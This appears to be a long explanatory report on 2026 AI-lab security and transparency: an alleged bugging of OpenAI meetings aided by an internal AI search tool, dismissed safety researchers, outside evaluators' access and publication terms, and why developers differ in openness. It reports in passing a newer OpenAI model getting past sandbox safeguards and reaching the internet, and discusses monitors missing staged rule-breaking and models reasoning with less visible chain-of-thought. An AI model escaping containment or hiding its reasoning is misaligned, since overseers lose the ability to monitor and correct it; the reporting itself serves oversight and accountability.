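Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, blamed competition. He wrote on X that AI companies' leaders cannot give up speed for security, even when the threat comes from the country's greatest adversaries. His explanation would account for the executives' answer, and it would apply equally to OpenAI's competitors.

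### The device behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. OpenAI dismissed him, and he has pleaded not guilty.

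The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the criminal complaint, which alleges that Alfozan installed the device on about 28 September. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), only they and their assistants could book the room, and Alfozan had no authority to enter it.

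The room had no security camera, but nearby cameras had repeatedly filmed him near it. After finding the device, OpenAI put a camera there, and prosecutors say it recorded him checking behind the television. He also left a bag unattended in another room. Staff who opened it found his wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*.

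OpenAI called the device "sophisticated". The complaint describes a small circuit board with a microphone, of a kind that Amazon sells for $24. Its sophistication came from modifications. Prosecutors say Alfozan encrypted the memory card and stopped data from passing between the device and the television. They also say someone used a chatbot account belonging to his wife to ask how to build and hide such a recorder.

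Investigators got nothing from the card at first. In November, a prosecutor told the court that they had later found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens from OpenAI meetings. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, reported that his personal laptop held more than 160 hours of audio, including a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. Prosecutors said he had recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. He installed the device on 28 September and OpenAI found it on the 30th, so it cannot have recorded all of those meetings in that time. If the prosecutors are right, he must have used another recorder or also placed this one earlier without anyone noticing.

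OpenAI said in October it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. This is consistent with the prosecutors' account, since recording a meeting doesn't require access to any of those. He allegedly uploaded some files to Dropbox, according to UA.News' *US prosecutors link former OpenAI employee to Saudi Arabian authorities*. Controls on data leaving OpenAI's network would not have stopped uploads from a personal laptop on another connection.

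### A wiretapping charge, not a spying charge

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations, a crime that carries up to five years in prison. They don't have to prove that the conversations contained trade secrets or that he meant to help a foreign government. In the Linwei Ding case, prosecutors had to prove both to convict him of economic espionage.

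American officials nevertheless presented the arrest as a matter of national security from the first day. In a later court memo, prosecutors said Alfozan had exchanged messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. He allegedly agreed but wanted to wait until his OpenAI shares vested. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh dated three days after his arrest, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office was in contact with*. One of his lawyers said he had booked the trip in advance. Prosecutors themselves noted in the memo that he was about to start two months of parental leave.

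A job offer from a royal is a possible motive, but it is not evidence that anyone asked for or received recordings. In November the prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence of spying, trade-secret theft or work for another country's government. A week later one prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements can be true, because having such material is not legally the same as stealing it. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intention, which is hard to reconcile with dozens of recorded meetings.

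On 24 November Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." As of December, the court had set the trial for 20 January 2027, and the defence planned to ask for a later date.

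### Why an internal search tool raises the stakes

To help plan the recordings, Alfozan allegedly used an AI tool that OpenAI gives its employees. The complaint calls it a productivity tool, and the Financial Times identified it as Codex. According to Kikar HaShabbat, an Israeli news site, between 17 August and 16 September he asked it where outside partners usually met OpenAI's staff, and asked for a list of that day's meetings in a particular room. The Free Press Journal quotes a query about "leadership and exec" locations.

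Prosecutors say he also asked about OpenAI's meetings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and about a visit by officials from the Saudi communications ministry on 9 September. He then asked for internal context on the visit, such as Slack messages. Reuters reports that he looked for the OpenAI officials most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

Companies often give employees more access than they need. This often does no harm, because most people never find most of what they can open. An engineer with access to 200,000 documents and messages would need more than 400 eight-hour days to skim them at one a minute, and would also have to recognize which ones were related. A room's floor plan, an assistant's calendar entry and a Slack message about a visitor's lunch are each harmless alone. An AI tool can find all three in seconds and tell the engineer that the visitor, a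 minister, will be in the fourth-floor room at two o'clock.

The tool can do this without breaking any rules. Even if it shows employees only what they already have permission to see, it makes those permissions far more revealing than they were when granted. The same is true of code. Reuters notes that the size and complexity of OpenAI's monorepo may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now sort through it. An intruder who takes over an employee's account may also get the search tool.

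Limiting the tool would slow honest employees down, because new engineers learn their way around by asking such questions. Keeping a record of what people ask would be a less disruptive defence. Alfozan's alleged queries became part of the case against him, and a company could have software flag an engineer who keeps asking about executives' meetings. OpenAI, however, seems to have identified him only after it found the device.

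### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, publicly called the report "confused". Within weeks an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak.

Security officers called in several employees, including the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The Wall Street Journal described the meetings in an article that ran in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, of passing on the secret, and wanted to see the employees' conversations with him on Signal,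 an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later.

OpenAI said the dismissed employees had violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and had not lost their jobs for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman added that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

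The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. Balesni and Korbak both had official reasons to talk to him:

- Balesni had written a proposal that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He says OpenAI authorized him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.
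- OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, the outside evaluator, on its inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. METR had hired Greenblatt to help. Korbak says they talked both on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal.

Wang, a safety researcher, says that OpenAI, by contrast, told her she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove this access, but it had not done so. In September, by her account, she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem but did not say what was.

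The disappearing messages are ambiguous evidence. Korbak called them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they protect a conversation if someone later steals the phone. They also erase the record that could have shown whether he and Balesni kept to what OpenAI had authorized. An employer has a fair reason to want such conversations on a channel it can check, particularly when the other person is not its employee. But breaking that rule does not show that anyone leaked Astra's design, and OpenAI has released no evidence of a leak.

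The safety question here is also hard to separate from the secret. Whether people can read a model's reasoning depends partly on its architecture, so a researcher who warns outsiders about losing that visibility is talking about the kind of design that OpenAI most wants to hide. Leopold Aschenbrenner lost his job in 2024 after a similar dispute over what he could show outside researchers. Korbak has asked for written rules on what staff may tell an auditor, and through which app. Such rules would have made both sides' positions easier to judge.

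He also says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His account is secondhand and he has a grievance, but people who are afraid to speak are unlikely to confirm it under their own names. In October the three wrote to OpenAI's board, urging the company to work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI told the Journal that it already did and would soon announce more such work.

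### What OpenAI has changed

Most of the changes OpenAI has announced since July deal with hackers and with its own models. In August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, one person told Reuters. OpenAI has confirmed such an effort, but not the fraction. Sottiaux has since taken charge of an internal programme to secure the company's systems. OpenAI says in *The defender's window is closing* that it declared an internal "code red" and brought together more than 250 people from its security, applied and research groups to work on hundreds of systems.

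That work led to what OpenAI calls a Defense Factory, a partly automated process for repairing flaws. When a person or program finds a flaw, software investigates it, merges duplicate reports and tests whether an attacker could use it. The process then assigns the flaw to an owner, sends a tested repair to a reviewer, and checks again once the repair is in use. This should help with reports that languish, like Wardle's. In *The Defender's Window*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lists "forgotten permissions" among the old weaknesses that AI now makes easier to find. Employees told the Times that Brockman makes many of OpenAI's daily security decisions with Stuckey.

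OpenAI also began tightening sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability had made this work more urgent. In September OpenAI disclosed that a newer model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and a review of older records turned up other cases that nobody had noticed. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

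In November, after Reuters asked it to comment on employees' complaints, OpenAI announced that it was planning its "next internal security sprint". It does not appear to have said how many employees can still read the monorepo, or whether engineers can still use its internal AI tool to find out who is meeting in which room.

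## 2026: What outside evaluators may see and publish

Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, had asked for written rules on what employees may tell an auditor. That autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating such rules with the auditors.

A company that publishes all its safety evidence gives some of its secrets to competitors and attackers, but if it publishes none, the public has to take its word. As a compromise, it can let a few outsiders read the confidential material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this reason for the company's own programme, explaining that it wants to be publicly accountable but considers some of the relevant information commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors.

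Readers still can't check the evidence, so it matters who can change the report. Suppose an evaluator finds that a lab's monitoring software missed 12 of 200 staged attempts to break its rules. If the lab has to approve the report, it can stop the evaluator from publishing any of this. If the lab can only redact, it might remove the description of how the 12 attempts got through, but it would have to leave the number. If the evaluator may also criticize redactions, it can tell readers that it saw no good reason to remove the description.

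### Negotiations over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said both companies were privately asking for far more control. The companies feared that published findings could reveal trade secrets, and that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to competitors. The two people said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

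Neither company flatly denied this. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

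These replies and much of what the sources said can both be true, because a company that defines "confidential" broadly enough can use a right to redact like a veto. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

OpenAI had published its own principles on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles give developers time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding about the company's conduct.

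More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for outside evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October the evaluator METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and be open about limits on access.

### Anthropic's three tiers

The next day Anthropic announced that it was giving METR "employee-like access", the highest of three tiers it was developing. Reuters described the terms.

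| Tier | Evaluator named so far | What the evaluator sees | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | None | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can publicly challenge |
| Third | METR | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Much the same as in the second tier |

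Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

Anthropic says it cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material, according to the passages of Anthropic's announcement that Infobae quotes.

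This description of the terms is Anthropic's, and METR did not immediately respond to Reuters. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before, on narrower terms. To review the first, in 2025, METR read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and interviewed key employees. METR judged that the redactions in the public version were justified on balance, but thought some of Anthropic's conclusions might be overconfident.

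On 5 November 2026, METR published a review of what Anthropic had written about the risks of automating AI research. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a recent report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development had caused concern in the field. This is some evidence that Anthropic lets evaluators publish uncomfortable findings, though it is unclear how much of that work relied on the new access.

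In the first tier, SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. This tier offers less reassurance because, if Anthropic approves a favourable review, readers cannot tell whether it would have approved an unfavourable one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture.

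### Why architecture is the hardest category

Anthropic does not share its models' architecture with METR because it considers the risk of a leak high, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. An evaluator could remember a valuable design, such as running a model's middle layers eight times for each token, and take that knowledge elsewhere, as a departing employee could.

But the same design could change how much researchers should trust the model's written reasoning, which they read for signs of deception. Suppose two models solve a problem and each writes 12 lines of working. The first does most of its reasoning in those lines, while the second does most of it internally. An evaluator who saw only the transcripts might trust them equally, but if she also knew the designs, she would know to examine the second model more closely.

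In summer 2026, according to the Journal, AI company employees discussed efforts to build models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Tests can partly make up for an evaluator's limited knowledge of a model's architecture. She can forbid the model to write out any steps and see how hard a problem it can still solve. This gives her only a minimum for how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down, because it may be capable of more than her test shows.

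### What OpenAI has allowed

OpenAI began with a short inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. The company told the Journal that Mia Glaese, its head of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing its intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research originally had two days on site, which grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

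OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's August report. The two groups also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They praised the access they eventually got.

On 22 October OpenAI and METR described a longer pilot. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one Redwood employee had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR said OpenAI had again redacted some of what METR could share. By March, Anthropic had let a METR employee do a similar three-week exercise.

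OpenAI announced four further assessments on 16 November. The table compares the two earlier exercises with the two new assessments whose terms are best known.

| Exercise | Evaluators' time at OpenAI | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| August inquiry, METR and Redwood | Six days | OpenAI redacted non-public information |
| October pilot, METR and Redwood | Three weeks | OpenAI redacted some findings |
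| Apollo Research | Four months | OpenAI may request redactions; Apollo needs confirmation of what employees say |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer says her team switched off a monitor for a week, for example, Apollo has to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm her account. If OpenAI refuses, the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* allow Apollo to disclose the refusal. The rule guards against publishing employees' mistakes, but an employee's warning may reach her employer before it reaches the public.

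Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published the terms of its access to OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report which ones OpenAI refused. Transluce may not publish results about internal models, which is a serious limit because companies use their newest models internally before selling them. But an unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

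The other two assessors are METR and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower project than it had proposed. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some.

The November terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work, that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

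### Evaluators can leak too

METR handles secrets from several competitors, which makes it an attractive target. METR said in February 2026 that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model may see its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves.

New METR employees practise answering awkward questions. METR warns them that they can reveal a secret by titling a calendar event, betting on a public prediction market, or confirming that METR does not have access to something. If an employee denies working on three companies' models and declines to comment on the fourth, a listener can guess that METR is working on the fourth.

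METR also limits which programs can run on its computers and monitors those computers for signs of intrusion. In two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole a key to models that were already public and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

One of Reuters' sources said the companies discussed preventing leaks between competitors by having their employees watch evaluators at work and by barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR is now assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, so such a ban would have to apply to individual evaluators. Anthropic's agreement already walls off the six METR employees from their colleagues.

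### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence for the pilot study behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company received a private report and could decide which pieces of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control, according to METR. These terms already gave evaluators much of the independence they were still negotiating over in October.

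xAI was not among the participants, but METR's *Featured Research* lists it among companies that have provided access to models and free use of them. Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House accord of September 2026, which calls for independent evaluation but doesn't say what evaluators may see or publish.

Outsiders can test open-weight models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot without permission and publish what they find unredacted. But the weights don't contain records of training or of incidents inside the company. It is unclear whether any Chinese developer shows such records to independent evaluators.

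### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. In the report, they must summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks and describe how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to use any. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

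The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, as does the Californian law that xAI is challenging. The AI Act also requires them to keep technical documentation that European officials can demand. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers of the most capable models send officials detailed safety reports. They publish only summaries of these reports, when doing so is needed to address the risks, and can leave out commercially sensitive information. The code also calls for outside evaluation in many cases and asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it does not specify what "appropriate" means.

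### Doubts about the evaluators

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell noted that banks get whole teams working from procedures established over decades.

Suppose evaluators read 300 transcripts chosen at random from 100,000. If the model misbehaved in 1% of them, the evaluators have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it misbehaved in only ten, the chance is about 3%. Evaluators can use AI agents to search the rest, as METR and Redwood did in August. But the two groups acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Krell still preferred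 six evaluators to none. METR can afford to hire more because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Companies also choose who examines them. For example, OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of it. A company has a legitimate reason to screen people who will see its secrets, and Transluce says OpenAI can screen its employees on grounds of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These concerns would justify rejecting an individual who posed a risk, but not letting the company choose which organization examines it.

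Non-profit evaluators depend on developers mainly for access rather than money. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, and Transluce is taking none for the OpenAI pilot, though both use computing power that developers provide. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know this access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood conceded that they had worried their August report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it.

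## Why the developers chose differently

By late 2026 the six developers had six different combinations of openness and secrecy. In the table, "documented" means that the claim comes from the company or a court filing, or that anyone can check it. A company's own statement counts even if nobody has verified it. "Reported" means that the claim comes from unnamed sources or critics, and "unknown" means that there is no reliable public account.

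| | Weights | Methods | Safety findings | Internal access | Staff speech and travel | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Best models closed, gpt-oss open (documented) | Mostly withheld (documented) | System cards (documented) | Some projects tented, much code widely readable (reported) | Non-disparagement clause dropped in 2024 (documented) | Four assessments, with limits (documented) |
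| Anthropic | Closed (documented) | Withheld (documented) | System cards, Risk Reports and research (documented) | Two-party authorization for weights; few people know the key methods (documented) | Unknown | METR has "employee-like access" (documented) |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini closed, Gemma open (documented) | Six-month embargo on strategic papers (reported) | Framework and long safety reports (documented) | Unknown | Papers need several approvals (reported) | Took part in METR's pilot study (documented) |
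| Meta | Best models closed, others open (documented) | Extra review of some papers (reported) | Test results, with a full report promised (documented) | Unknown | Enforces a non-disparagement agreement (reported) | Took part in METR's pilot study (documented) |
| xAI | Two older models open (documented) | Withheld (documented) | System prompts; system card for Grok 4 came late (documented) | "Restricted and controlled", it told a court (documented) | Confidentiality agreement for every employee (documented) | Gives METR access (documented) |
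| DeepSeek | Open at launch (documented) | Published, apart from data (documented) | Very little (documented) | Unknown | Some staff need permission to travel (reported) | Unknown |

The claim about Meta's staff comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which accuses the company of actively enforcing such an agreement. All five unknowns concern what people may read, say or inspect. None of them involves xAI, mainly because it described its internal controls when it sued Xuechen Li. Explanations of why companies differ are therefore much easier to test on weights and papers than on internal rules.

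### What the two main indices measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which was still the latest in October 2026. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade companies' safety practices using 37 indicators. The latest edition of these grades came out in July 2026.

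| Developer | Transparency Index, out of 100 | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | B+ |
| Google DeepMind | 41 (Google) | C | B− |
| OpenAI | 35 | C | B− |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F | D− |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 14 | F | D |

The scores for DeepSeek and xAI come from the index's own website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The other four come from *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops* on Aigazine, a little-known site. These scores are probably right, because Aigazine's scores for the seven companies in the middle of the ranking average 36, the figure Wan and colleagues report for that group.

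DeepSeek has low scores in the Transparency Index even though it publishes its weights and much of its training method. The index gives one point out of 100 for open weights and another for a detailed description of the architecture. Other questions cover data suppliers, the number of users and how a company enforces its rules. Google and OpenAI scored higher than DeepSeek despite getting no points for basic information about their models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* lists ten companies that disclosed no key information about energy, carbon emissions or water, including all of these six developers except Meta.

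The Safety Index's information-sharing grade covers system prompts, published rules for a model's behaviour, incident reports and voluntary commitments. None of its ten indicators concerns weights or training methods. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The grade therefore partly measures whether a company agrees with the institute's politics.

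Neither index measures security. The Transparency Index gives a company a point for disclosing how it prevents theft of its weights, so a lab that describes mediocre defences could score higher on this point than one that keeps excellent defences secret. The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it.

The average Transparency Index score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The drop exaggerates how much more secretive companies became, because the researchers had made some questions harder and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. But some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously shared. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), Stanford's separate AI Index found that developers most often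 released models through an API in 2025 and rarely shared training code.

A pressure on every company can explain this trend, but not why DeepSeek publishes what Anthropic withholds. The two companies differ in country, founders, funding and much else, so it is hard to tell from comparing them which difference matters. A change in how much one company publishes is better evidence, because most of those things stay the same.

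### Beliefs about danger

Leaders who think a publication would help people do harm have a reason to withhold it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness about source code and science could also tighten competition just as advanced AI arrived, though he thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good in both the short and the long run. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its competitors and a safety method would delay its next model by three months. The lab can use the method and stay ahead. If it publishes its training methods and its lead shrinks to one month, it will fall behind if it uses the safety method.

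A developer that accepts this argument should publish safety findings and hide methods, which is almost exactly Anthropic's rule. But that rule also suits Anthropic's business, so GPT-2 is clearer evidence that concern about misuse affects what developers release. When OpenAI withheld the full model in February 2019, it had no language model on sale. It released the weights nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Commercial interest alone would not explain why OpenAI gave the model away once it seemed less dangerous.

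Mark Zuckerberg kept the first Muse Spark closed in April 2026, but Meta published a later version in October. Danger does not easily explain the first decision, even though the later version had extra safety training.

Beliefs about danger can also lead developers to choose openness. Zuckerberg says he fears that one company or government will control superintelligence, and publishing weights is a reasonable response to that fear. One therefore can't predict a company's choice from its leaders' concern about danger without knowing which danger they have in mind.

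*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to work out whether a publication would help attackers or defenders more. It is more likely to help defenders if attackers would have found the knowledge anyway or cannot use it, and if a good remedy exists that defenders can spread easily. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the maker can write a repair within weeks and send it to users automatically. But when a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks.

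Many people who argued for releasing language models in 2019 borrowed their reasoning from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this was a mistake, because openness probably does less for security in AI than in software. They also rejected the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, arguing that a researcher should instead ask what decision she would want the whole field to make. By that standard, it is hard to defend Google's policy of sometimes accepting weaker security when similar models are no better protected.

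In their framework, the people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use it but could not have made the discovery themselves. A fraudster can use downloaded weights but not a paper on training a trillion-parameter model, which could teach another AI lab a great deal. A developer that worries mainly about criminals should therefore guard its weights more closely than its methods. OpenAI, Meta and xAI have each released the weights of some models while withholding the training data and much of the method, which looks more like worry about competitors. Bostrom's argument suggests that this choice would also make sense for a company that feared other labs would build dangerous models.

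### Place in the race

A leading company can lose its advantage by publishing. A company that is behind has less to lose, and releasing free models can win it users and force the leader to cut prices. We would therefore expect leaders to be more closed than followers, and a company to change its policy when its position changes.

The rankings fit this explanation well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that on 1 September 2026, the top four models on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability were closed and the next four were open. OpenAI's return to open weights also fits. The company released gpt-oss seven months after Sam Altman admitted that DeepSeek had narrowed OpenAI's lead.

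Meta's decisions only partly fit this explanation. The explanation implies that Meta would become more open after the disappointing Llama 4, but Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed. Its later release of Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open fits better, because Chinese companies had by then replaced Meta as the leading source of open weights.

DeepSeek's choice is the hardest to explain. R1 made it the best-known AI developer in China, so it had a lead over Alibaba and Moonshot to protect, yet it published V4 with a detailed account of the model's design and training. DeepSeek was still behind the best American companies, and the need to win users from them explains why it released the weights but not why it published the paper, since a customer who wants a cheap model doesn't need to know how DeepSeek stopped its training errors from jumping.

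The reply also shows how flexible the explanation is. DeepSeek was ahead in China but behind worldwide, so anyone can make its behaviour fit by choosing which group of developers to compare it with. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is hard to explain with either comparison, because its weights were already public when it overtook Fable 5 on a coding ranking.

### How the company earns money

If a company sells access to a model, publishing the weights lets other firms host the same model for less. A company that earns its money elsewhere can use a free model to support its main business. David Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in 2023 that large companies can use open AI to entrench themselves, because outsiders build on their tools while a few companies still control the computing power.

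*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expresses this reasoning mathematically. A developer sets a price and decides how much technical information to publish. A business customer then adapts the model for its own product, and later a competing developer enters the market. The published information also makes the competitor's model easier to adopt, while the customer's experience with the original model makes it cheaper to stay with that model.

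Suppose a firm that makes hospital software will have to spend $100,000 next year adapting either its current supplier's model or a competitor's. If it stays, its experience will save it $30,000. If it switches, the tools and documents its current supplier has published will save it $50,000, so at equal prices it will switch. The supplier can keep the firm by publishing less, so that switching saves only $20,000. If the firm had enough experience to save $60,000 by staying, the supplier could keep it without publishing less.

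In the model, the developer's best strategy depends on how much this experience is worth:

- When it is worth little, the developer publishes everything and charges a high price until the customer leaves.
- When it is worth more, the developer keeps the price high but restricts what it publishes, so that the customer stays.
- When it is worth a great deal, the developer charges less, which encourages the customer to build up experience, and can publish more again.

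Openness therefore falls and then rises as customers become more attached to a model. Xu and colleagues cite gpt-oss and Meta's move from Llama to Muse Spark as reasons to study the question, but they do not test their model on either case. Nobody outside the companies has the data on customers' costs needed to do so.

Other researchers emphasize that companies can choose partial openness. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) examines developers that release partially open models that don't meet the definition of open source. The Llama licences also fell short of that definition. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) defines "strategic market openness" as openness that serves a company's aims, and applies the term to Meta and to Chinese firms under trade restrictions. But the term covers both commercial and non-commercial aims, so almost any open release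 would qualify.

Meta is the best evidence that revenue affects whether developers publish their models. In 2024 Zuckerberg justified publishing Llama partly on the grounds that Meta did not sell access to models. Once Meta began selling access, it kept the weights of its best models closed. Zuckerberg controlled the company throughout, but other things at Meta had changed by then, so revenue may not have been the only cause.

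DeepSeek again fits the pattern worst, since it sells access to V4 and also gives the model away. Its hedge-fund parent made it less dependent on sales than most companies. But outsiders invested in June 2026, two months after V4 came out, so it is too early to say whether DeepSeek will stay open with investors who want a return.

The three highest scorers on the Transparency Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. According to Stanford CRFM, companies of this kind scored about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind their models. Business customers may demand more information. But the three companies also have less to keep secret, because none of them develops the most capable models.

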